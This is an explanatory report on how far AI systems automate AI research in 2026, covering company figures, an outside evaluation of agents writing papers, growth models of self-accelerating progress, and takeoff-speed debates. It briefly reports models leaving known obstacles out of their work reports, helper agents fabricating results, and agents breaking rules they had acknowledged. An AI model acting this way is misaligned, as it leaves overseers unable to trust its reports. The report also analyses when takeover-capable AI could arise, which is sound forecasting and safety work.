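In late 2026, AI systems do much of the coding, monitoring and troubleshooting at the leading AI companies, while people still choose most of the research directions. Most of the evidence for this comes from the companies, since outsiders can't see how staff use unreleased models. OpenAI described its research organisation in two reports dated 6 September and 18 November 2026, and Anthropic has published figures on its code and research. A group led from Princeton University has also tested whether agents can answer an open research question without help.

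### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often coding agents complete research tasks without help from the researchers who assigned them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

In September, OpenAI explained how it had produced an earlier set of success rates. An AI agent estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This may have inflated the rates, because tasks with clear results are probably easier for agents than tasks with debatable ones. The September rates also counted tasks in which a researcher intervened. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more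 than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures are therefore a better guide to what agents can do alone.

Success varies greatly by task type. The table combines rates from two news articles on the November report, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

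| Type of task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models (inference) | 25% |

In an experiment on the order of training documents, for example, an agent could usually monitor the training runs by itself, but would fail about two times in three if it tried to launch them without help.

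OpenAI warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference coding tasks. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the delegated tasks and inference coding the rest, the overall success rate is 36%. If monitoring's share grows to three-fifths, the overall rate rises to 57%, even though the agents are no better.

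The September report gives some reason to suspect such an effect. Between January and August, the agents' output grew notably in technical help and monitoring runs, the two types of work they do best. But the change in delegation could also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved. OpenAI could separate the two effects by testing old and new models on the same tasks.

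The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers gave to agents, so it doesn't measure the share of research that AI does. It also doesn't show how much time the agents save, which depends on how long people spend checking the results. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour whether or not it succeeded. Delegating the task saves about 11 minutes on average with a 23% success rate and about 53 minutes with a 46% success rate, so doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved. If checking took an hour and a half, delegation would waste time on average even with a 46% success rate.

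Researchers evidently find the agents worth using. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. By October, the median had risen to about $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users reached about $23,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once during their busiest periods.

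These figures measure how much work agents attempt, but it is harder to tell how much research results from it. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so agents may not account for the whole increase. There is clearer evidence that agents have replaced some technical support. Several teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the company's main internal help channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where they asked them instead.

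### Who has the ideas

OpenAI also reported where its researchers thought the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers who worked on pre-training (the main training run) credited every central idea to people, although AI models had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, pre-training researchers described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Infobae, one of them credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named.

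This is a small change, and the evidence for it depends on people's memories of who suggested what. Success rates on assigned tasks wouldn't measure it, because an agent could finish every task perfectly and never propose one. The researchers still thought they were better than agents at judging which ideas deserve attention and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop" that they had to review closely before using it at a larger scale. One pre-training researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

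OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output depended only on its headcount, agents would have to make each remaining person about 67% more productive to offset a 40% cut.

That calculation is only a rough guide, since nobody had to lose colleagues. People who have reorganised their work around agents would also suffer more from suddenly losing the agents than they gained from adopting them. But the two answers suggest that researchers would rather lose a given percentage of their colleagues than the same percentage of their chips, which matters because automation adds labour but not chips.

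### Anthropic's figures

According to Anthropic figures summarised by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Coding is only one part of AI research, and the figure doesn't show how much human coding AI replaced. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and an agent adds 400, AI's share is 80% but the agent hasn't replaced any of the engineer's coding. The figure also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

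Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to measuring who does the research. The share of work that Claude "leads" (level AL4) rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make these ratings from internal records. The ratings may overstate Claude's role if a researcher worked out the plan in conversation or on paper and the records show only Claude's contribution. A constant bias could not explain such a large rise, but the bias might have grown if staff began to record more of their work in conversations with Claude.

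OpenAI counts how often agents succeed at tasks that people gave them, whereas Anthropic estimates how much of all its research and development Claude leads, so neither company's figures can confirm the other's. Google has said less. It reports using AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or developing research ideas, to degrees that vary by task. That could be true whether its agents ran whole projects or only answered occasional questions.

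### The tests behind OpenAI's High rating

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra, but not the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, as High for AI self-improvement. To reach that level, a model must help about as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. Astra was the first model at this level that OpenAI released outside the company.

In a review of the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI on Substack as thezvi, lists five tests that OpenAI used:

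- **Internal Research Debugging:** the model receives code and logs from failed OpenAI experiments and has to find the cause of each failure.
- **KernelGen 1P:** it writes a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference program while giving the same output.
- **NanoGPT:** it reduces the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of prediction accuracy.
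- **PostTrainBench Lite:** it improves an existing language model at a given task through further training, with a fixed budget of time and computing power.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** it trains a model on data from a machine-learning competition, and OpenAI ranks the model's predictions against reference solutions.

Each of these five tests has a known answer or a measurable score. That suits the High level, which is about help with engineering, but a model could do very well on all of them without being able to choose a worthwhile research question. Mowshowitz calls the improvement on NanoGPT "a huge jump", but notes that scores fell elsewhere and that OpenAI showed little curiosity about why. He thinks the tests are too narrow to give a full picture by themselves, but good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

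In one poll, OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers to choose between its latest internal model and a mid-career human engineer with a model from 2024. All but one preferred the latest model. This comparison is very close to the one in the definition of High, so the result supports the rating, though the researchers were judging their employer's product.

According to the system card, both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher or AI classifier relying on such a report might count a failed task as finished.

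### An outside test with two unpublished papers

Outsiders can rarely check what AI companies claim about their agents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with further training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) points out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution.

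Public tests mostly cover tasks with a fixed score, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and AI agents have beaten human experts at some of them. A few developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025 a Sakana system produced three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider peer review too unreliable to settle how well AI can do research. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

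Kirgis and colleagues used a method called shadow evaluation. They found researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, and gave AI agents the main question of each paper. The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have found the answers online or learned them in training.

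One question was about the personas language models can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that differ from the data it was designed for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and could use the open web, a computer and rented graphics chips. Each had $3,000 to spend on running the AI model and six days to write a paper, including a 24-hour extension. The original authors had helped choose budgets they thought were sufficient for the question.

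The authors firmly rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the data paper a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. But they found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents handled the engineering far better than most of the study's collaborators had predicted. They repaired their computing set-ups, reviewed the literature and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one technical fault. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about the engineering, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents also reported negative results instead of inventing positive ones. On five occasions, helper agents made up or misreported results, but the main agent caught the errors each time.

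Most of the problems came from the agents' decisions about what to do next. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, largely because of small tests on artificial data. It then concluded that no approach of this kind could work and spent the remaining days on a paper defending that conclusion. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

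The agents could ask an AI reviewer to read their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again with a different approach. They left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both broke rules they had acknowledged earlier, and their papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

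Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software to check whether the agent software or the choice of model had caused the first attempt to fail. The new agent improved on that attempt by finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced no significant new result.

### How much two cases can show

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. Before the study, the median prediction among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. At that rate, both papers would fail about half the time. Even if agents could write an acceptable paper 70% of the time, both would fail in about one study out of eleven.

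The logs are more informative than the two scores because they show agents making similar mistakes on different questions and with different models. They also suggest that larger budgets would not have helped much, since the first two agents didn't use all of theirs. But the study had no human comparison group, and most researchers would probably struggle to write a good conference paper from scratch in six days. The rejections therefore show that the agents fell short of a finished paper by experts, but they don't show that people would have done better in the same time.

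Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the human reviewers knew AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own methods. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which could have influenced what questions the study asked and how the team interpreted the logs. But the AI reviewers found many of the same faults, and the team released its reviews and much of the other material so that others could check its conclusions.

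It is also unclear how much the leading companies depend on this kind of open-ended research. For example, once somebody has proposed changing the order of training documents, agents can test hundreds of variations against a measurable score. A company could speed up a lot of its work this way even if its agents couldn't write a good conference paper. It would still need somebody to notice when a whole line of work is unproductive, because failing to notice this was the agents' main weakness in this study.

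Developers might fix that weakness by using AI reviewers to reward better research during training, if AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but they can't tell whether their AI reviewers recognised quality, because both final papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

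Like OpenAI, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do a lot of the engineering but were much weaker at judging research. Premise 1, that AI systems will come to do most AI research, is therefore well supported for coding and routine experimental work, but it is still a forecast for the choice of research directions. The outside study used models from before GPT-6, so it can't rule out that newer systems have better judgement. The best evidence on whether they do is the testimony of OpenAI's own researchers, who described only a modest change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

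### When full automation might come

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, the most specific date any company has given. In September it reported "strong progress" towards this target. The system would still work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet its goal without fully automating research. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't protect its systems sufficiently. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI proposed in November that AI companies publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement, but said this did not mean it intended to make AI development fully autonomous.

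According to OpenAI's figures, its agents had about 0.15 unassisted successes for each failure on tasks of four to eight hours in March 2026 and 0.54 in October, a 3.6-fold increase in seven months. If this ratio kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 12 by the target date of March 2028, a success rate of 92%. But these tasks take a person at most a working day, so that rate would not show that an agent could direct a project for months. Changes in how people delegate work to the agents may also account for part of the trend.

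Chan and colleagues cite "tentative extrapolations" in which AI automates research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Such dates depend heavily on the assumed rate of improvement. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Five doublings would bring that to 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. AI would reach that level around the end of 2027 if each doubling took four months, but not until early 2029 if each took seven. Even then, it would succeed at tasks of that length only half the time, and the measurement would mostly cover tasks with clear goals.

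Full automation, as in the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher, also requires research taste, which METR's forecast of 99% automation in about 2032 doesn't model separately. If agents keep improving faster at engineering than at judging research, most of the work could be automated roughly when METR forecasts, but the last part much later. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The results could show whether agents' judgement is catching up with their engineering.

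## When AI progress would speed itself up

Premise 2, that the feedback loop will make AI progress much faster, holds only if AI systems do the research and each improvement they make adds more research effort than the next improvement requires. Economists have a standard model for this kind of problem, which they developed to explain why economies have grown at a fairly steady rate while employing more and more researchers. Its simplest application to AI assumes a company that has fully automated its research, has a fixed supply of chips, and never waits for experiments or training runs.

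### The growth model

Let A be the level of a company's software, so that A doubles when the company can get twice as much AI work out of the same chips. Let R be research effort and g the yearly growth rate of A. The model is:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort raises the pace of progress. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, which lowers λ. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 52%. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace for the same number of researchers.

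While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so the company has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace. After full automation, R rises with A, because software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. If A starts at 1 and g₀ is the growth rate at the start, the model becomes:

g = g₀ × A^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β or, equivalently, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles r times.

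*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such researchers. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes. The values of r in the table assume that the AI researchers never duplicate each other's work.

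| Outcome | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fades | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

If progress accelerates like this, all the later doublings take eight months in total, after which the model predicts infinitely good software. That is impossible, so r has to fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do.

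Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after full automation takes a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in ten months. They very roughly compare this with the recent yearly gain from software and hardware combined. AI systems could already do all AI research by then, so an r below 1 would not by itself make that period safe.

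When r is above 1, the model also gives the time needed for any particular speed-up. The growth rate g itself grows at a rate of (λ−β) × g, which means that 1/g falls by λ−β each year. For progress to become ten times as fast, 1/g has to fall by nine-tenths of its starting value, and this takes:

t = 0.9 / ((λ−β) × g₀)

After a tenfold speed-up, g becomes infinite in only a ninth of the time already elapsed. Any forecast of a tenfold speed-up therefore uses the model close to the point where it stops making sense.

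### Estimating r from past progress

Researchers can estimate r before full automation from past human research. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the effects of the two exponents must have balanced, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Eth and Davidson rely most on an Epoch AI analysis of image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months. With effort measured by the number of researchers, this gives an r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a mathematical method for allocating limited resources), 1.6 for the data efficiency of game-playing systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also make a cruder calculation for algorithms in general.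 Efficiency rose by about 28% a year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7%, which gives an r of 4.

These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as improvements in further training and entirely new abilities. Allowing for these, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 1 and 4 today. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose hardware stays fixed, because growing computing power may have made many past discoveries possible.

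In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made newer estimates for Epoch AI, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. They covered computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Chan and colleagues report a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, entirely above 1. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

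Ho and Whitfill distrust their own data, partly because a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a network design feature that came to language models from computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for software, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace.

They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, when its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, as Ho and Whitfill assume, r is 0.96 and progress would fade. But if training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the more recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use, r is 1.6 and progress would speed up.

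Both methods also assume that automated researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments. Ho and Whitfill roughly correct for a fixed supply by dividing r by three, which puts all their central estimates below 1.

### Ten times as fast in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's estimates held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. They average the estimates for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software then raises the pace by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 8.5 doublings, which take about 17 months if the first takes 4.5 months.

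The formula for t gives a slightly shorter time, 15 months, if software is improving at a rate of one doubling per 4.5 months when the process begins. Chan and colleagues have a slightly lower starting rate because they treat 4.5 months as the full length of the first doubling, during which progress is already speeding up.

Their calculation starts from today's pace, which is cautious, because a company that had just gained the equivalent of millions of researchers would probably start faster. But the calculation requires r to stay the same while software becomes more than 350 times as good on the same chips.

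The λ of 1.40 is a bigger problem. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon it does depends on the difference between λ and β. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.6, β would be 0.43 and a tenfold speed-up would take about three years. The estimate of a year and a half is therefore much less certain than the claim that progress would accelerate, which is itself uncertain.

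### Human researchers and AI researchers

All these estimates of r come from human research and may not apply to AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill point out that economists designed the model for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. During an intelligence explosion, research effort might grow by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in a few years. The model doesn't limit how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it predicts almost instant progress if a company adds enough of them. In reality, some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits what extra researchers can achieve, but Ho and Whitfill say this version is harder to estimate.

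Better software may also produce better AI researchers instead of more of them. The assumption that R rises in proportion to A holds exactly if software improvements only reduce the computing power needed to run AI systems. But the estimates of r measure the computing power needed to train a system, and when that falls, companies usually use the savings to train a more capable one. Chan and colleagues call it "potentially questionable" to treat twice the training efficiency as twice the number of researchers.

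This could make r either too high or too low. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would contribute little to AI research. If a few brilliant researchers can do work that no number of mediocre ones could, then making AI researchers more capable would increase research effort by more than the model assumes. But if A measured the systems' intelligence, it might have grown more slowly than training efficiency, which would lower r.

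Automated researchers could also think faster, which people can't do. Under Forethought's median assumptions, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by 23%, while doubling their speed raises it by 41%, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Past growth in human research came from hiring, so the historical data don't include this advantage.

The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt any narrow range for r, but it doesn't show that progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of the existing data would add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose, for example, measuring how much past software progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms.

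### How far the acceleration could go

The standard model has no upper limit on how much software can improve, so it can't predict how much progress an intelligence explosion would produce. Forethought added a limit and simulated what would happen after a company deployed ASARA, which provides 900 times the labour of the company's human researchers. The simulation keeps the company's computing power fixed and draws four inputs at random from wide ranges.

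| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 to 16 | 11 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because researchers duplicate work and share a fixed supply of chips. In one of Forethought's calculations, AI researchers that think 30 times as fast make progress 5.5 times as fast, and having 30 times as many of them multiplies that by 2.8, for a total of about 15. Five human AI researchers whom Forethought cites gave estimates from 2 to 20 for the speed-up in AI progress as a whole, which implies about 10 for software alone. Forethought chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made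 the easier improvements.

Forethought began its estimate of r with the 1.4 from image recognition. It doubled this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It lowered the estimate to 3 because computing power for experiments would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware. Finally, it subtracted 0.5 because ideas will probably be harder to find by 2030, which left an estimate of 1.2.

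Small changes to these steps affect the answer. The first adjustment, the doubling, is a compromise between machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments. With a factor of 1.7, the same steps would give an r of 1.0, the threshold between progress fading and accelerating.

The limit on software is even more speculative. Forethought assumes that training ASARA would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime, and treats this as one measure of how much more efficient training could become. It then estimates how much better than people an AI system could be at learning. A person takes in perhaps a billion pieces of information in 30 years, much of it irrelevant to their work, whereas an AI system could learn from far more material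 chosen for the purpose. Combining the two parts and allowing for uncertainty in both, Forethought estimates that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. That is 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about one order of magnitude a year from software and hardware combined. According to Forethought, Ege Erdil, who also doubts that full automation is near, is sceptical that such an explosion would last beyond a single order of magnitude.

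The simulation lowers r by the same amount with every doubling of software, until r reaches zero at the limit. In the median case, r falls to 1 about a sixth of the way to the limit, after slightly less than two years' worth of progress. Progress slows from then on, although it is still much faster than today.

Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 40% chance that three years of progress would happen within four months. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Forethought also estimates a 20% chance that at least ten years of progress would happen within one year.

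Much of this result comes from the assumed initial speed-up. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power, which stays fixed in the simulation. Three years of overall progress in one year therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. If software progress stayed at its initial pace, Forethought's range for the initial speed-up would give a 60% chance of at least three years' progress in one year and a 17% chance of at least ten. The full simulation gives similar chances, 57% and 18%, because runs that accelerate and runs that slow down roughly cancel out over a year.

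The feedback loop matters more over shorter periods. If the pace stayed constant, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21%, about half the figure from the simulation. But the one-year forecasts depend mainly on how much 900 times as much labour would speed up progress at the start, and the evidence for that is a few surveys and simple calculations.

Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. It also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually before ASARA arrives, and another in which companies have to train each new system from scratch. Both versions led to the same broad conclusion.

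### Dangerous AI before a boom in chip production

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks there is about a 50% chance that a "software-only singularity" is feasible. He means that AI systems could improve software enough to match more than a 500-fold increase in computing power beyond the existing trend, or about five years of progress in algorithms.

Greenblatt's estimate rests on guesses about how much algorithms, hardware and research labour have grown each year, and on how much researchers think they would slow down with less computing power. He later said that his original calculation contained a mistake and referred readers to a correction. With the correction and a fixed supply of chips, his inputs give an r of about 0.9 if algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year and 1.0 if they improve fourfold. These figures assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the research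 labour AI can provide. After reading a comment by Davidson, Greenblatt thought it more likely that the labour would roughly quadruple, which would double the figures to about 1.8 and 2.0, well above the threshold of 1. He gave his 50% estimate before making this change.

In a joint post, Greenblatt and Mallen argue that it is often more useful to ask instead whether a company could build AI capable of taking over the world before it needed AI to increase chip production more than tenfold beyond the existing trend. Such an increase would require new factories, which take a long time to build. It would also make the power of AI obvious to the world and give outsiders some influence. For example, a company that needed many more chips would depend on ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, so ASML and the Dutch government could demand a say in how it used AI. If dangerous AI came before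 the increase in chip production, the world would not get this delay or warning.

A sharp transition could happen even if r were below 1. A single large speed-up from automation or a major new algorithm might be enough. A company could also buy chips from factories that now make them for phones and other products. Greenblatt and Mallen estimated that AI used only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. An r above 1 would not guarantee a sharp transition, because the acceleration might be too slow to matter before chip production grew.

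Greenblatt thinks there is a 75% chance that a company could build takeover-capable AI without the increase in chip production, and a 60% chance that one would. Both figures assume that AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040. The difference between 50% and 75% is the part of his concern that doesn't depend on a self-sustaining software explosion.

The 75% figure depends on what counts as takeover-capable. Greenblatt and Mallen define it as AI with more than a 25% chance of taking over, possibly together with a company or government, if nobody else had powerful AI. A reader objected that existing AI might already qualify, since a country with sole access to advanced AI would have an enormous advantage. Greenblatt agreed that the definition was a problem and suggested a stricter one, which would require that interventions on known human institutions within a few months could no longer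 prevent a takeover.

Another reader doubted that software would pull ahead of hardware at all. Past AI progress came from increasing computing power, spending and research together. Hardware has always grown more slowly than algorithms have improved, so the historical trend already includes that difference. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from past software progress, which always happened while the supply of chips was growing. But for most of that history, better software also did little to increase the supply of researchers, and full automation would change that. The trend therefore doesn't show whether software could keep improving quickly with a fixed supply of chips and a rapidly growing supply of researchers.

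## Partial automation and the tasks that remain

The returns to research effort, r, indicate whether progress would accelerate at a company that has fully automated its research. Before full automation, people still do part of the work, and AI systems often wait for them. A company could therefore automate its research at a steady rate and still get most of the speed-up at the end.

### Why the last tasks matter most

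Suppose people would need 100 working days for a research project whose steps have to happen one after another. AI takes over a share f of the work and does it k times as fast as people. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. In the table, k is 30, the thinking speed that Forethought specifies for ASARA.

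| Share of work done by AI | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1.7 | 51.7 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 3 | 13 | 7.7 |
| 99% | 1 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 23 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 30 |

Automating the first half of the work slightly less than doubles the pace, while automating the last tenth nearly quadruples it. When AI does 90% of a project that would take people 100 days, the project takes 13 days, and human work accounts for 10 of them. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only ten times as fast.

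If AI took over another tenth of the work every six months, research would be 4.4 times as fast after four years and 30 times as fast after five. The change would be even more abrupt if faster research also sped up the next round of automation. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that early AI systems speed up AI research a little and later ones speed it up many times, so the last stages take much less time than one would naively expect. Suppose automating each tenth takes six months of research at the original pace, and each round proceeds at the speed reached after the previous one. Full automation then arrives after 34 months instead of 60, and the last tenth takes less than four weeks.

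### Christiano's case for a gradual change

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects the acceleration in AI progress to start early and happen gradually. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI that is mediocre at improving AI will therefore come before one that is very good at it, and companies will use the mediocre one because even a small advantage is valuable to them. By the time the better system arrives, progress will already be faster, and weaker systems will have made some of the improvements it could have made.

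Christiano's "slow" takeoff would still be very fast by ordinary standards. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of his debate with Yudkowsky, he expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. His forecast is about the world economy, and a company might automate most of its research before the economy changed much.

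Yudkowsky accepted that a weaker system would come first but replied that it might come only a month, or even an hour, earlier. He returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile, in which a *k* of 1.001 produces very different results from a *k* of 0.999.

Christiano was right that AI systems mediocre at AI research would come before systems that can do all of it. Companies have used mediocre ones for some time, and none has disclosed a system that can do all the research alone. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* similarly says that automation is in some sense already happening and is unlikely to arrive as one recognisable event. This makes a jump from no AI help to full automation impossible, but it doesn't rule out a late burst of speed. To rule that out, it must also be true that a slightly worse AI produces only a slightly smaller speed-up. But by Amdahl's law, an AI that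 can do 90% of the work provides only about a quarter of the speed-up of one that can do all of it.

### What makes the change gradual or abrupt

Amdahl's law treats every step as indispensable, but in practice a team can partly make up for mediocre ideas by testing more of them. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, so a shortage of one limits the use of all the others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives how far unlimited AI labour could raise research effort while people still have to do some of the tasks. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is 10 times the human level at an elasticity of 0, 100 times at 0.5, and about 370 times at 0.61. The acceleration comes earlier when AI can more easily compensate for the missing human work.

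These ceilings also assume that people move to the tasks AI can't do. Suppose a company has 900 engineers and 100 people who choose the experiments. If AI takes over the engineering and the engineers are just as good at choosing experiments, ten times as many people can choose them, and research effort could rise tenfold. If none of the engineers can choose experiments, the original 100 people still choose them at the same rate, and automating 90% of the work may not speed up research at all. The company would then get nearly the whole speed-up at once, when AI learned to choose experiments too.

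A single new model might also automate all the remaining tasks at once if they depend on one ability, such as noticing that a line of work is unproductive. If they require different skills, AI will probably master them at different times.

When research speeds up depends on what "steady" automation means. If AI takes over an equal share of the total work at each step, the speed-up comes late. If it takes over half of the remaining work at each step, research becomes 1.9, 3.6, 6.5, 10.7 and then 15.7 times as fast, with no jump at the end. Christiano expects something much closer to this second pattern.

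### More AI labour and fewer human tasks

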